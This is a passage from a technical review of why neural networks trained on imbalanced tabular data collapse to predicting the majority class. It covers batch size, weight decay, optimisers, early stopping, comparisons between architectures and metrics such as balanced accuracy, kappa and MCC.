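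The researchers also trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten equally common classes. Moving batch normalisation from its standard position before the activation to after it made training faster and reduced the early tendency to favour one class. The theory fit real images closely in CIFAR-10 but less closely in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits whose pixels are similar from one image to the next. It may also fit tables with strongly correlated columns less closely. None of these experiments used tables or imbalanced classes, so only the mechanism supports changing the normalisation of a tabular network.

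### Minibatches with no positives

The chance that a minibatch of B randomly drawn rows contains no positives is (1 − π)^B. The table gives this chance for three batch sizes.

| Prevalence | 32 rows | 64 rows | 256 rows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 38% | 14% | 0.04% |
| 1% | 72% | 53% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 94% | 77% |

To keep the share of batches with no minority-class rows below 5%, each batch needs about 3/π rows, where π is the prevalence of the minority class. That is 100 rows at a prevalence of 3% and 3,000 at 0.1%.

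Batches with no positives, which are common when batches are small, make training noisier but don't shift it towards predicting negatives on average. At the constant-score solution, a batch pushes the output bias by the share of positives in the batch minus π, the share in the training data. In batches of 32, the push is −0.03 with no positives, +0.001 with one and +0.03 with two, and the average over all batches is zero. The expected gradient for the feature weights doesn't depend on the batch size either.

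Larger batches do not fix the slow learning of rare classes either. Kunstner, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models*, found that gradient descent learned rare classes slowly even when every step used the whole training set. Larger batches also mean fewer steps per pass. One pass through the 10,000 people in the running example takes 313 steps with batches of 32 and about 40 with batches of 256. If the number of passes is fixed, training with larger batches may end before the network leaves the plateau.

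In the main experiment on batch size, reported in *Simplifying Neural Network Training Under Class Imbalance*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2023) trained an image network on versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with different degrees of imbalance. Under strong imbalance, small batches gave the best test accuracy, although many of them contained no images from the rare classes. Batch size hardly mattered when the classes were balanced. The researchers suggest that the extra noise from small batches reduces overfitting.

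The *E. coli* table studied by Mustapha and colleagues is weak evidence for the opposite, because the network trained on it collapsed early and a typical minibatch held no positives. But this was one table with seven positives, and the collapse concerned the start of training rather than the final model. Noise could plausibly slow a network's escape from majority-class prediction and still improve its predictions on new rows afterwards.

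### Weight decay and minority collapse

Weight decay adds a penalty to the loss, usually λ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. The penalty is zero when all the weights are zero, but the network then ignores its features and gives every row the same score. If the penalty is strong enough, this solution has the lowest total loss, and more training will not help.

A very small network shows how strong it has to be. Suppose that one centred feature x passes through two linear layers with weights v and a, so that the log-odds are

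z = b + a·v·x,

and that the penalty does not apply to the output bias b. Only the product c = a·v affects the scores. The cheapest way to reach a given c is to make the two weights equal in size, which costs λ|c|. Near c = 0, using the feature lowers the cross-entropy loss at a rate of π(1 − π)d, where d is the distance between the class means. The feature is therefore not worth using if

λ ≥ π(1 − π)d.

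If a feature's class means are one unit apart, weight decay makes the feature worthless only when λ is at least 0.25 with balanced classes, or at least 0.029 when 3% of rows are positive. Common settings are much smaller. With λ = 0.0005, the feature becomes worthless only when fewer than about one row in 2,000 is positive, or one in 200 if the class means are 0.1 apart. Weight decay is therefore an unlikely cause of a constant score at moderate imbalance, but a plausible one when positives are very rare or the features are weak.

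With three or more such layers and any λ above zero, the penalty rises faster than the loss falls as c moves away from zero. The constant-score solution is therefore always a local minimum, though a network that starts with large enough weights might not end up in it.

A better-known result about regularisation concerns a different failure, in which a network trained on several common and several rare classes gives all the rare classes the same probability, whatever the input. Fang, He and colleagues (2021) call this minority collapse in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*. Each class has its own last-layer weights, and in a simplified model of training, these become identical for all the rare classes once the imbalance ratio passes a finite threshold. In the model, tighter limits on the size of the weights, which correspond to stronger weight decay, lower the threshold.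 When the researchers trained two kinds of image network on ten-class sets of photos, the collapse began close to the imbalance ratio that their model predicted.

Minority collapse cannot happen in a table with two classes, because the one rare class has no other rare class to merge with. Suppose a table has healthy people and people who each have one of three rare diseases. After minority collapse, the network cannot tell the diseases apart, but it may still tell the sick from the healthy. If the table instead has only two classes, healthy and sick, a network that predicts only the majority class labels everyone healthy.

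Dang, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Features Model*, derived an exact threshold that does cover two classes. Like Fang and colleagues, they treat the features in the last hidden layer as free variables, as if the earlier layers could produce any values. One penalty, λ_W, applies to the last-layer weights and another, λ_H, to the features of every row. With N rows and K classes, a class with n_k rows collapses if

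n_k ≤ N² · K/(K − 1) · λ_W λ_H.

With two classes, the condition becomes n_k ≤ 2N² λ_W λ_H. In the running example, the 300 positives collapse if the product of the two penalties is at least 1.5 × 10⁻⁶, for instance if both are about 0.0012. Dang and colleagues used a λ_W of 0.0001 in their image experiments and a λ_H no larger than that. With both at 0.0001, a class would collapse only if it had two rows or fewer in a table of 10,000 rows, or 20,000 or fewer in a table of a million. The threshold grows this quickly because the model averages the loss over rows but adds up the feature penalty. Ordinary training doesn't penalize each row's features, so these numbers are a poor guide to real tables.

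When the positive class collapses, its features shrink to zero, and because the model has no output bias, every positive row gets a score of exactly 0.5. As long as the negatives have not collapsed too, they score lower, so the model ranks the training rows perfectly, unlike a model that gives every row the same score.

Complete collapse, as Dang and colleagues call it, is the closer match. The largest class also falls below the threshold, and all the weights and features become zero. In the running example, this requires a product of about 4.9 × 10⁻⁵. Every row then scores 0.5. An unpenalised output bias would move that score to the prevalence, which is the constant-score solution. Dang and colleagues recommend weaker regularisation to avoid complete collapse.

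In *Neural Collapse on Imbalanced Datasets and Open-Set Scenario*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) proved that giving each class equal weight, by averaging the loss within each class and then across classes, restores the symmetrical arrangement of features and weights that balanced data produce. In a binary table, this change also moves the best constant score from π to 0.5. Their result describes the minimum of the loss and does not guarantee that a network will reach it or predict well on new rows.

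### Why the optimiser matters

Plain gradient descent multiplies every weight's gradient by the same step size, so a weight with a small gradient moves slowly. Adam, a widely used alternative, divides each weight's gradient by a running average of its recent size. This makes it resemble sign descent, which moves every weight by the same amount and uses only the sign of its gradient to set the direction.

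Kunstner and colleagues explain the advantage with a toy problem in which each class k has its own weight and a share π_k of the data. With step size α, gradient descent multiplies each weight's distance from its best value by 1 − απ_k at each step. If α is 1, the distance for a class with 3% of the data halves about every 23 steps, while the distance for a class with 97% shrinks by 97% in one step. A much larger step size would make the common class's weight unstable. Sign descent is equally fast for both classes. For a simple classification problem, the researchers proved that a class's loss after time t is proportional to 1/(π_k t) under gradient descent, but falls exponentially under sign descent, at a rate that does not depend on π_k.

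Kunstner and colleagues found the same pattern in real training. In one experiment, they added about 10,000 rare classes, with five images each, to a set of handwritten digits. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the rare classes, which made up half of the data, while Adam learned both halves. Giving rare classes more weight in the loss helped gradient descent. These results concern training loss on text, images and artificial data, mostly with many classes. With two classes at a ratio of 99 to 1, slow learning of the rare class barely affects the average loss, as Kunstner and colleagues point out, but it matters a great deal for detecting positives.

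A binary network has one output, so its classes do not have separate last-layer weights. Adam can still help by changing how far the output bias moves relative to the feature weights. In the earlier example with one centred feature, the first step of gradient descent moves the bias 16 times as far as the feature's weight, while sign descent moves them equally far.

This advantage can disappear when the features are not centred. After ReLU, hidden units are never negative. When every score is 0.5, a unit's weight rises only if the unit's average is more than 32 times as high among positives as among negatives. Sign descent therefore lowers nearly all of these weights by the same amount, which mostly lowers every row's score together. *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (2025) reports a related result for a model of how networks store facts, in which Adam can learn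 unevenly when the vectors representing different items overlap.

The same paper found that Muon, a newer optimiser, learned evenly in either case. Muon treats the update to each layer as a matrix and gives all the matrix's main directions about the same strength. *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization* (2025) also reports that Muon did better than both Adam and gradient descent on rare and common words in a collection of children's stories.

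In *On the Comparison of Optimizers for Imbalanced Learning*, Lezane, Bachoc and colleagues (2026) calculated upper limits on how long a majority group can dominate training. The limit is proportional to 1/ψ² for gradient descent and 1/ψ for idealised versions of Adam and Muon, where ψ is roughly the minority's share of the data times how sharply its loss can curve. Halving the minority's share therefore quadruples the limit for gradient descent but only doubles it for the others. An upper limit does not show which optimiser is faster on a particular table, so they also timed linear regressions on two real tables. Halving ψ multiplied the ratio of gradient descent's dominated period to sign descent's by about 1.9 on one table and 1.3 on the other.

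They then trained networks on Covertype, a table of about 581,000 patches of forest, to separate lodgepole pine from all other types. The two labels are about equally common, but aspen, one of the other types, makes up only 1.6% of the rows. Early in training, accuracy on aspen was 63.9% with AdamW, a version of Adam, and 51.4% with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), gradient descent on minibatches. Accuracy on the remaining rows was 91.0% and 88.3%, respectively. This is good evidence that the optimiser affects how fast a tabular network learns a small group. It is weaker evidence about rare labels, because aspen shares its label with many other rows and a network that always predicted the more common label would be right only about half the time.

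The difference may also be temporary, in which case a faster optimiser matters most when training is short. In a similar experiment on photos, Lezane and colleagues found a gap of about six points between AdamW and SGD on the rare class during the first 30 iterations. Soon after iteration 40, accuracy had reached 99% on both the rare class and the rest.

### Stopping training on accuracy

Early stopping can end training while a network still predicts only the majority class, even if it would have learned to predict the minority class with more training. The software checks the network on held-out rows after each pass through the training data, stops if the chosen metric has not improved for a set number of passes (the patience), and restores the best version. If the metric is accuracy, predicting only the majority class scores very well from the start.

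The table compares a constant-score network with a perfect one on the earlier population, in which 5% of people have a true probability of 0.34, 15% have 0.06 and 80% have 0.005.

| Measure | Constant score of 0.03 | Perfect probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Cross-entropy loss | 0.135 | 0.091 |
| AUC | 0.50 | 0.88 |

A network can move from the constant-score solution to the below-threshold solution without any change in accuracy. If early stopping monitors accuracy with a patience of 10, and the network reaches the constant-score solution in the first pass, training ends after pass 11 and the software restores the network from pass 1, which is useless at any threshold. Without early stopping, training would have produced a below-threshold solution, which a lower threshold could have turned into a useful classifier.

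Accuracy can also fall as a network starts to find positives, which is why M1 is less accurate than M0. For the same reason, a search over settings such as the learning rate or weight decay can select whichever setting keeps the network closest to M0.

In their study of normalisation, Francazi and colleagues warn that short trial runs can lead researchers to choose settings that suit only the class a network already favours. In networks that began with a strong bias, overall accuracy early in training mostly reflected performance on that class. Their experiments used synthetic data and images with balanced classes, where this problem fades as the bias does. On an imbalanced table, the problem lasts throughout training.

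Stopping on validation loss avoids the tie between the two columns above. It can still end training during a plateau, so a rare outcome needs a higher patience setting.

### Tuning the ordinary settings together

Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues argue that careful tuning of ordinary settings can replace most methods designed for imbalance. On a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest, their tuned network reached 84.9% accuracy without any such method. Adding resampling lowered accuracy to 82.1%, and giving rare classes more weight in the loss lowered it to 81.8%. The test set was balanced, so ignoring the rare classes would have greatly reduced accuracy. Beyond a certain size, larger networks did worse on rare classes, which suggests overfitting.

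For tables, they combined SGD, small batches, label smoothing and sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each gradient after a small uphill step to steer training towards regions where the loss is flat. They compared the resulting networks with other models on three tables: Otto (product categories), Adult (incomes) and Covertype. Each network result is an average over 15 runs.

| Model | Otto | Adult | Covertype |
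|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 82.7% | 87.5% | 96.9% |
| Plain network | 83.0% | 87.4% | 97.5% |
| Network with the combined changes | 83.2% | 87.6% | 97.6% |

The changes added only 0.1 or 0.2 points to the accuracy of a plain network. About 24% of the people in the Adult dataset are positive, so always predicting the majority class would give about 76% accuracy, and the plain network was already far above that. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the changes can help a network that predicts only the majority class. It also changed several settings at once, so it can't show how much batch size or label smoothing contributed on its own.

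Label smoothing replaces the labels 1 and 0 with less extreme targets, such as 0.95 and 0.05, to stop a network from becoming overconfident about rows it has memorised. For a network with perfect probabilities, smoothing both classes equally pulls every score towards 0.5 but moves none across it, so the predicted labels stay the same. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues recommend smoothing the rare class more. In a binary table, lowering only the positive target to 0.95 would lower every score by 5%, and a row would need a true probability above 0.526 to be labelled positive, so any benefit would have to come from less overfitting. However, the formula in their paper smooths the common class more, because it divides the amount of smoothing by one minus the class's share of the data. At 3% prevalence, the negatives get about 32 times as much smoothing as the positives.

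Their most relevant finding for majority-class solutions may come from a simple check on images. They trained a network with SGD and no special methods at several levels of imbalance. Greater imbalance slowed training, but the network eventually fitted every training image, including the rare ones. Mustapha and colleagues later saw nearly the same result on 30 tabular datasets. In both studies, long training got the networks past the initial stage of predicting only the majority class, and poor results on new data came from overfitting.

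Later studies of tabular data still disagree about whether resampling helps, so they have not settled whether ordinary tuning is enough. Lezane and colleagues report that AdamW has an advantage on Covertype early in training. This is compatible with Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues' choice of SGD for the same table, because the latter measured accuracy at the end of training.

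## Which tabular models collapse in practice?

Both tree-based models and neural networks can predict only the majority class. Among the models discussed so far, the clearest cases are XGBoost and LightGBM, two tree-based methods that flagged 0.0% of the defaulters in the Home Credit table. Among neural networks, plain feed-forward designs come closest to this behavior in recent comparisons. It is unclear whether their design is the cause, because the models also differ in how carefully researchers tuned them and how well a shared threshold suits their scores.

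### How each model produces a score

The plain network described in earlier sections is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), also called a feed-forward network. Imbalance shrinks the gradient, which all the columns share, and this can make it hard for an MLP to learn from a column that only weakly predicts the positive class.

TabNet builds its score in several steps. At each step, a learned mask selects a few features of the row and gives many others a weight of exactly zero. TabNet then passes the selected features through a small network and adds the result to a running total. A feature with zero weight gets no gradient from that row at that step. Negatives dominate early training, so the mask could learn to ignore a column that matters only for a few positives. This is plausible, but none of the studies below tests it.

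TabTransformer and FT-Transformer use attention, which lets each feature's representation draw on those of the others. TabTransformer represents each category, such as an occupation, as a learned vector, applies attention to these vectors, and passes the results to an MLP along with the numerical columns. The vector for a category that appears in only a few rows gets few updates, so it may stay close to its random starting value even if the category is a strong sign of fraud.

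FT-Transformer also turns numerical columns into vectors, and computes the score from an extra vector that gathers information from all the features. If only one of 30 features is informative and attention starts out nearly even, that feature supplies only about a thirtieth of the average. Dong and Quan (2026) argue in *Efficient and Interpretable Transformer for Counterfactual Fairness* that such designs can also overfit small tables, because turning a single number, such as an age, into a long vector adds many parameters and makes the model relearn an order that the number already had.

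TabPFN and the similar TabICL don't update their weights for a new table, so they cannot get stuck on the training plateau described earlier. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describes them as scoring a row by retrieving similar labelled rows and taking roughly a vote of their labels. In one test, a transformation that erased the distances between feature values lowered these models' accuracy by 8 to 10 points, but an MLP's by only 4.3. When McDowell and colleagues gave TabPFN 25 labelled rows, 10% of them positive, only two or three rows could count towards the positive class.

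Gradient-boosted trees, such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost, start from the same score for every row and add small decision trees that correct it. Each tree sorts the rows into groups called leaves. In XGBoost, every row in a leaf has its log-odds shifted by

learning rate × Σ(y − s) / (Σ s(1 − s) + λ),

where the sums cover the rows in the leaf and λ is a penalty that limits large shifts. Suppose that boosting on the running example starts from a score of 0.03, and the first tree finds a leaf of 50 people, 17 of them positive. With XGBoost's default learning rate of 0.3 and λ of 1, the shift is 0.3 × 15.5 / 2.455, or 1.89. The score in that leaf jumps from 0.03 to 0.17 with one tree, and later trees move it towards the true share of 0.34. The jump is large because s(1 − s) is small when scores are near zero. Plain gradient descent on a network has no such correction.

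Trees can also lose a rare signal because of a minimum leaf size. By default, XGBoost does not create a leaf unless s(1 − s), summed over the leaf's rows, is at least 1, where s is a row's predicted score. At a score of 0.03, each row adds 0.029, so a leaf needs at least 35 rows. At a score of 0.001, it needs about 1,000. In a table with 0.1% fraud, the first trees would therefore have to put a cluster of 20 obvious frauds in a leaf with nearly a thousand other rows.

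### Three networks and LightGBM on bank fraud

Dong and Quan compared several of these models on the base version of the Bank Account Fraud data, the synthetic bank applications introduced earlier. The table has a million rows, about 1.1% of them fraudulent. The researchers tuned the networks for AUC on the training data, so the tuning did not reward labelling every application negative. They judged the default threshold of 0.5 unsuitable and used 0.12 for every model, because that threshold gave LightGBM, with its default settings, its highest F1 on the training data.

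F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and a model that finds no positives has an F1 of zero. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) averages precision over all levels of recall and does not depend on a threshold. A model that gives every example the same score has an AUPRC about equal to the prevalence of positives.

The table below gives the results on test rows. Dong and Quan don't report lift or the share of applications flagged, but both follow from their error rates, which imply that about 1.05% of the test rows are fraudulent.

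| Model | Accuracy | Lift (points) | Recall | Flagged | F1 | AUC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "not fraud" | 98.95% | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.01 |
| Feed-forward network | 98.83% | −0.1 | 7.2% | 0.3% | 0.115 | 0.868 | 0.123 |
| TabTransformer | 97.73% | −1.2 | 24.8% | 1.7% | 0.187 | 0.864 | 0.108 |
| FT-Transformer | 98.44% | −0.5 | 22.7% | 1.0% | 0.234 | 0.896 | 0.161 |
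| LightGBM | 98.12% | −0.8 | 26.2% | 1.4% | 0.227 | 0.895 | 0.144 |

Every trained model is less accurate than a rule that labels all applications legitimate. The feed-forward network is the most accurate of the four, but it finds the least fraud. Even at a threshold of 0.12, it labels nearly every application legitimate. At 0.5 it could flag no more applications than at 0.12, so its recall would be at most 7.2%.

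The feed-forward network has an AUPRC about 12 times that of a constant score, and it ranks applications slightly better than TabTransformer on both AUC and AUPRC. But TabTransformer finds more than three times as much fraud because its scores exceed the 0.12 threshold more often. The feed-forward network is therefore close to a below-threshold solution, and lowering the threshold would probably close most of the gap in recall.

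Dong and Quan write that accuracy and the two error rates are less informative because they depend heavily on the threshold. F1 has the same weakness, although they treat it as one of the more reliable measures. The feed-forward network's low F1 is mostly due to a threshold they chose for a different model.

FT-Transformer does better than the feed-forward network on every measure in the table except accuracy, including the two that don't depend on the threshold. Its design, or the tuning that came with it, seems to have helped the model learn here. Size does not explain the difference, since the researchers' own attention-based model, FCorrTransformer, reached an AUC of 0.893 and a recall of 23.5% with about 11,000 parameters, compared with 75,000 for the feed-forward network.

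LightGBM has no clear advantage over FT-Transformer on the test rows, even though the threshold was chosen to suit LightGBM. Its F1 fell from 0.338 on the training data to 0.227 on the test data, a sign of overfitting that tuning might have reduced. The results table gives one figure per model, with no spread across random seeds, so small differences, such as AUCs of 0.896 and 0.895, mean little.

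### A network that gave every insurance policy the same prediction

In Dong and Quan's second experiment, the models had to predict the amount claimed on business insurance policies rather than a class. The table has 235,636 policies with 581 features, and only 0.79% of the policies had a claim. The feed-forward network collapsed completely, predicting 202.4047 for every policy "despite extensive optimization".

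That figure is close to the average claim over all policies, which is about 218 because most policies had no claims and the rest averaged 27,508. The average over the training rows may differ slightly. The network therefore apparently stopped at the optimal constant solution described earlier, the regression counterpart of a constant-score solution.

FT-Transformer and LightGBM did not collapse on the same data. But the features hardly reduced the error of any model, and test root mean squared error ranged only from 3,306 to 3,312. A network therefore has only a weak gradient leading it away from a constant prediction. LightGBM also had an advantage because it can use missing values directly, whereas the researchers filled them in with averages and most common values for the networks.

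A much larger comparison also found plain networks weak on this kind of task. *MultiTab* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on 196 tables, including 24 regression tasks with highly skewed targets. It scaled the errors on each table so that the best model scored 0 and the worst 1. On the skewed targets, the plain MLP had the worst average, 0.594, compared with 0.395 for FT-Transformer and 0.245 for CatBoost. These scores show that the MLP predicted poorly, not that it predicted a constant, but they make the insurance result less surprising.

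### TabNet, TabPFN and trees on hospital records

*An Empirical Study of Machine Learning Robustness and Scalability* (Brima and Atemkeng, 2026) compared six models on two large collections of hospital records. MIMIC-IV-ED covers about 425,000 emergency department stays at a hospital in Boston, and eICU covers about 200,000 intensive care stays at hospitals across the United States. The seven tasks included predicting a patient's diagnosis, length of stay and discharge destination. Most of the tasks had more than two classes.

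Brima and Atemkeng tested a single decision tree, a random forest (which combines the votes of many trees), XGBoost, TabNet, TabPFN v2.6 and TabICL. They trained the first four both without class weights and with each of three schemes that give rare classes more weight in the loss. They used TabPFN and TabICL without modification. They ran each of the resulting 18 configurations with 10 random seeds.

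To vary the imbalance, they set a minimum number of rows that a class needed to stay in the data, with 15 different minimums on MIMIC-IV-ED and 8 on eICU. They described the result with three measures:

- the imbalance ratio between the largest and smallest class
- the standard deviation of the class shares divided by their average
- the entropy of the class shares, scaled so that 1 means equal classes and 0 means a single class

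For the running example, with 3% positives, these measures would be 32, 0.94 and 0.19. Lowering the minimum adds more of the rare classes, which increases both the imbalance and the number of classes to tell apart. The experiment cannot separate these two effects.

Brima and Atemkeng mainly report macro F1, the unweighted average of the F1 scores for each class. They show each model's values only in charts, and their text compares the models by average rank.

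| Model | MIMIC-IV-ED | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN and TabICL | Best | Intermediate or second |
| XGBoost | Competitive with the best | Best |
| Random forest | Generally low | Second or intermediate |
| TabNet | Generally low | Lowest |

The eICU column lists alternatives because the paper contradicts itself. Random forests and decision trees come after XGBoost in the discussion, but TabICL and TabPFN come after it in an appendix. The paper also sometimes calls its measure "weighted" F1, although the formula gives every class the same weight.

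TabNet's macro F1 fell most sharply as imbalance increased, and the researchers advise against using it for highly imbalanced clinical tables. TabNet may have predicted only the majority class, but its macro F1 could also have been low because it confused the rare classes with one another. The paper reports neither the recall for each class nor the share of rows TabNet assigned to each, so readers can't tell which happened.

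Macro F1 can rule out a collapse, however. If a task has K classes and the most common one makes up a share p of the rows, always predicting that class gives a macro F1 of

(1/K) × 2p / (1 + p),

which is always below 1/K. With four possible destinations, such as admission, discharge, transfer and death, the limit is 0.25. Brima and Atemkeng give a range of 0.70 to 0.80 for their optimised models on this kind of task, so those models were finding some of the rarer classes. The range does not say how TabNet did under the most severe imbalance.

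The tuning also favoured XGBoost. Brima and Atemkeng gave each trainable model 100 tuning trials, but they varied seven of XGBoost's settings and only three of TabNet's (the learning rate, weight decay and batch size). They kept TabNet's number of steps and the strength of its feature selection fixed. TabNet's learning rate halved after every three passes without improvement, and training stopped after 15 such passes in a row. On a long plateau, the learning rate would fall to an eighth of its earlier value or less before training stopped, which would make leaving the plateau even slower.

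Class weights made less difference than the choice of model. Unweighted models often did as well as weighted ones and sometimes better, which suggests that an unweighted loss does not fully explain TabNet's weak results. Random forests also ranked low on MIMIC-IV-ED, so weak results were not limited to neural networks.

### Do networks cope worse with imbalance than trees?

Lee and colleagues found no general disadvantage for neural networks on classification tasks. They grouped tables by class entropy and compared the models' cross-entropy loss, again scaled from 0 for the best model to 1 for the worst.

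| Model | More balanced tables | More imbalanced tables |
|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.204 | 0.218 |
| LightGBM | 0.293 | 0.266 |
| CatBoost | 0.515 | 0.596 |
| MLP | 0.401 | 0.302 |
| FT-Transformer | 0.268 | 0.165 |

Both networks do better, relative to the other models, on the more imbalanced tables, and FT-Transformer has a lower loss there than any of the trees. But the imbalanced group may contain many tables with three or more classes. FT-Transformer's loss of 0.165 on that group is almost the same as its 0.167 on multiclass tables, and TabR, another network, also has similar losses on the two groups. The results could be different for detecting one rare outcome. Cross-entropy also does not show how many rows each model labelled positive. Lee and colleagues tuned every classifier for accuracy, which can favour settings that keep a model near the majority baseline.

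Pretrained in-context models do especially well on imbalanced tables. Lee and colleagues compared TabPFN with ModernNCA, their best network overall, on the 42 tables small enough for TabPFN. TabPFN won on 29 and tended to win where the classes were less balanced. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction*, Baesens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) tested 33 classifiers on 14 tables of loan defaults, and also lowered the share of defaults step by step. Newer versions of TabPFN and TabICL had the best average results, with the largest gains on small samples and under strong imbalance. However, even a model with the best scores can still need a lower threshold to label any rows positive.

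An MLP trained on imbalanced card payments found fewer frauds than XGBoost but was far from predicting only the majority class. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2025) reports that, without resampling, the MLP found 66% of the frauds in the test data and XGBoost found 76%. About 94% of the payments that each model flagged were frauds. Resampling the training data to balance the classes raised recall to 81% for the MLP and 82% for XGBoost, but the MLP's precision fell to 79%. Lowering the MLP's threshold instead might have had a similar effect.

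The evidence on TabNet outside the hospital study is mixed. *Performance comparison of artificial intelligence models* covers patients who return to an emergency department within 72 hours. TabNet's recall was 81% with resampling and 65% without it. Judging by the reported figures, the model flagged more than a third of patients in both cases, so it was not predicting only the majority class. The share of positive patients also appears to have differed between the two tests, at about 17% in one and 23% in the other, so the size of the fall in recall is uncertain.

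In *Enhancing Metabolic Syndrome Prediction with Hybrid Data Balancing and Counterfactuals* (2025), TabNet had the highest recall of the models trained without oversampling, and the MLP had the lowest F1. TabNet also had better AUC and AUPRC than several types of MLP in *Explainable tabular deep learning models for antenatal cesarean delivery prediction*.

Results on breast cancer recurrence suggest that TabNet's weakness relative to trees may have little to do with imbalance. *Multi-Modal Machine Learning for Breast Cancer Recurrence Prediction* (2026) reports AUC at several class ratios. On data from a single source, TabNet reached 0.727 with equal classes, compared with 0.803 for a random forest. At three negatives per positive, it reached 0.735, compared with 0.801 for XGBoost. The gap is slightly smaller on the imbalanced data, but the two comparisons use different tree models and a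 ratio of 3 to 1 is mild.

### Is the architecture to blame?

The threshold often explains a classifier's very low recall better than the architecture does. The feed-forward network and TabTransformer rank bank applications about equally well but differ threefold in recall at the same threshold. The trees on Home Credit found no defaulters at a threshold of 0.5, although their AUC was about 0.72. Changing the architecture without checking the threshold could produce another model whose scores for the minority class fall below it.

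The insurance result is the best evidence against the feed-forward design itself, since FT-Transformer learned something from the same policies. But the result comes from only one dataset, and Dong and Quan do not say how many random starts they tried. The earlier experiments on training suggest that a different learning rate or optimiser might have allowed the feed-forward network to stop predicting a constant.

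A shortage of positive examples is unlikely to explain either of these results, because the bank table has around 10,000 frauds and the insurance table has 1,870 policies with claims. It is a more plausible cause in tables such as the *E. coli* data, which has seven positives, or when TabPFN has only 25 labelled rows.

Random starting weights can also make an architecture look better or worse than it is. *A Reliability Study of Explainable AI for Freight Mode Classification* (2026) reports 100 runs of each model. An MLP with two hidden neurons had an average accuracy of 83.3%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, because it occasionally settled on a poor solution. With 64 neurons, the standard deviation was 0.9 points. The freight data do not have a rare positive class, but the same problem could affect tables that do. If a model collapses in one run out of ten and has a balanced accuracy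 of 0.80 in the others, its average is 0.77. A reader who sees only that average would probably think the model is slightly worse and miss that it sometimes fails completely. Brima and Atemkeng averaged their 10 runs before ranking the models, so their ranks would not show such failures.

Some studies correct for imbalance from the start, so their results are little evidence of how an architecture behaves with an ordinary, unweighted loss. *Tab-PET* (2025), which tests a change to tabular transformers, weights each class inversely to its frequency. In a table with 3% positives, each positive would count about 32 times as much as each negative. *Data Balancing Strategies* (2025), a survey, calls it an open question whether newer tabular architectures reduce the need for resampling. It suggests that attention might reduce the influence of the majority class but does not present this as a finding.

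Most of these disputes would be easier to settle if papers reported the predicted-positive rate. If a paper gives precision and recall, readers can calculate a closely related figure, since recall divided by precision equals the number of rows flagged per actual positive. This ratio is 0 for a model that flags no rows and 1 for a model that flags as many rows as there are positives, whether or not it flags the right ones.

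| Model and data | Recall | Rows flagged per actual positive |
|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward network, bank fraud (threshold 0.12) | 7% | 0.3 |
| FT-Transformer, bank fraud (threshold 0.12) | 23% | 0.9 |
| LightGBM, bank fraud (threshold 0.12) | 26% | 1.3 |
| MLP, card fraud, no resampling | 66% | 0.7 |
| XGBoost, card fraud, no resampling | 76% | 0.8 |
| TabNet, return visits, no resampling | 65% | 1.6 |

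Only the feed-forward network on bank fraud comes near zero. The hospital study lacks the figures needed for this calculation, so TabNet's results there are ambiguous.

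## How does accuracy hide the collapse, and which metrics reveal it?

When positives are rare, accuracy mostly measures performance on the negatives. The table compares M0, which labels everyone in the running example negative, with M1, which finds 174 of the 300 positives and produces 485 false positives.

| Metric | M0 | M1 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| Lift | 0 | −3.1 points |
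| Weighted F1 | 0.955 | 0.950 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.500 | 0.765 |
| Recall | 0 | 0.580 |
| Precision | 0/0 | 0.264 |
| F1, positive class | 0 | 0.363 |
| Macro F1 | 0.492 | 0.665 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.335 |
| Matthews correlation | 0/0 | 0.364 |

M0 scores higher than M1 on accuracy, lift and weighted F1. Lift does show that M0's 97% accuracy is no better than the baseline, but it subtracts the same baseline from both models' accuracies, so it cannot rank M1 above M0.

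Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the two classes in proportion to their size. The negative class makes up 97% of the average, and M0 scores slightly higher on it than M1 does (0.985 versus 0.968). M1's much larger lead on the positive class gets a weight of only 3%. Weighted recall is even less useful, since it always equals accuracy. Macro F1 weights the two classes equally, so M0 drops to 0.492.

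Cohen's kappa compares a model's accuracy with the accuracy it would get by flagging the same number of people at random. For M1, which flags 6.6% of people, this chance accuracy is 90.8%. M1's actual accuracy is 3.1 points higher, out of a possible 9.2, so its kappa is 0.335. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the Pearson correlation between predicted and true labels, both coded as 0 or 1.

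A model that flags nobody has a balanced accuracy of 0.5 and a kappa of 0, but so does a model that flags everyone and, on average, one that flags people by coin toss. The predicted-positive rate, which is the share of people the model flags, distinguishes these cases.

### Metrics that become zero divided by zero

M0 flags nobody, so its precision is undefined: zero true positives divided by zero flags. The MCC is also undefined, because the number of flags is a factor in its denominator. F1 is defined for M0 if the software computes it from counts, as 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN), which gives 0/300. Kappa is also defined for M0, and becomes 0/0 only when the true labels and the predictions all belong to the same class.

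Software packages handle undefined metrics differently. By default, scikit-learn's precision function returns 0 and prints a warning when precision is undefined, but users can set it to return 1 or a missing value instead. The library's MCC function also returns 0 when MCC is undefined. In R, the yardstick package returns a missing value for undefined precision.

How the software handles M0's undefined precision on the positives can change which model scores higher. Macro precision, the average of the precision on each class, is 0.625 for M1. For M0 it is 0.485 if the undefined value counts as 0, and 0.985 if it counts as 1. If the software drops the undefined value from the average, M0 gets 0.97, its precision on the negatives alone.

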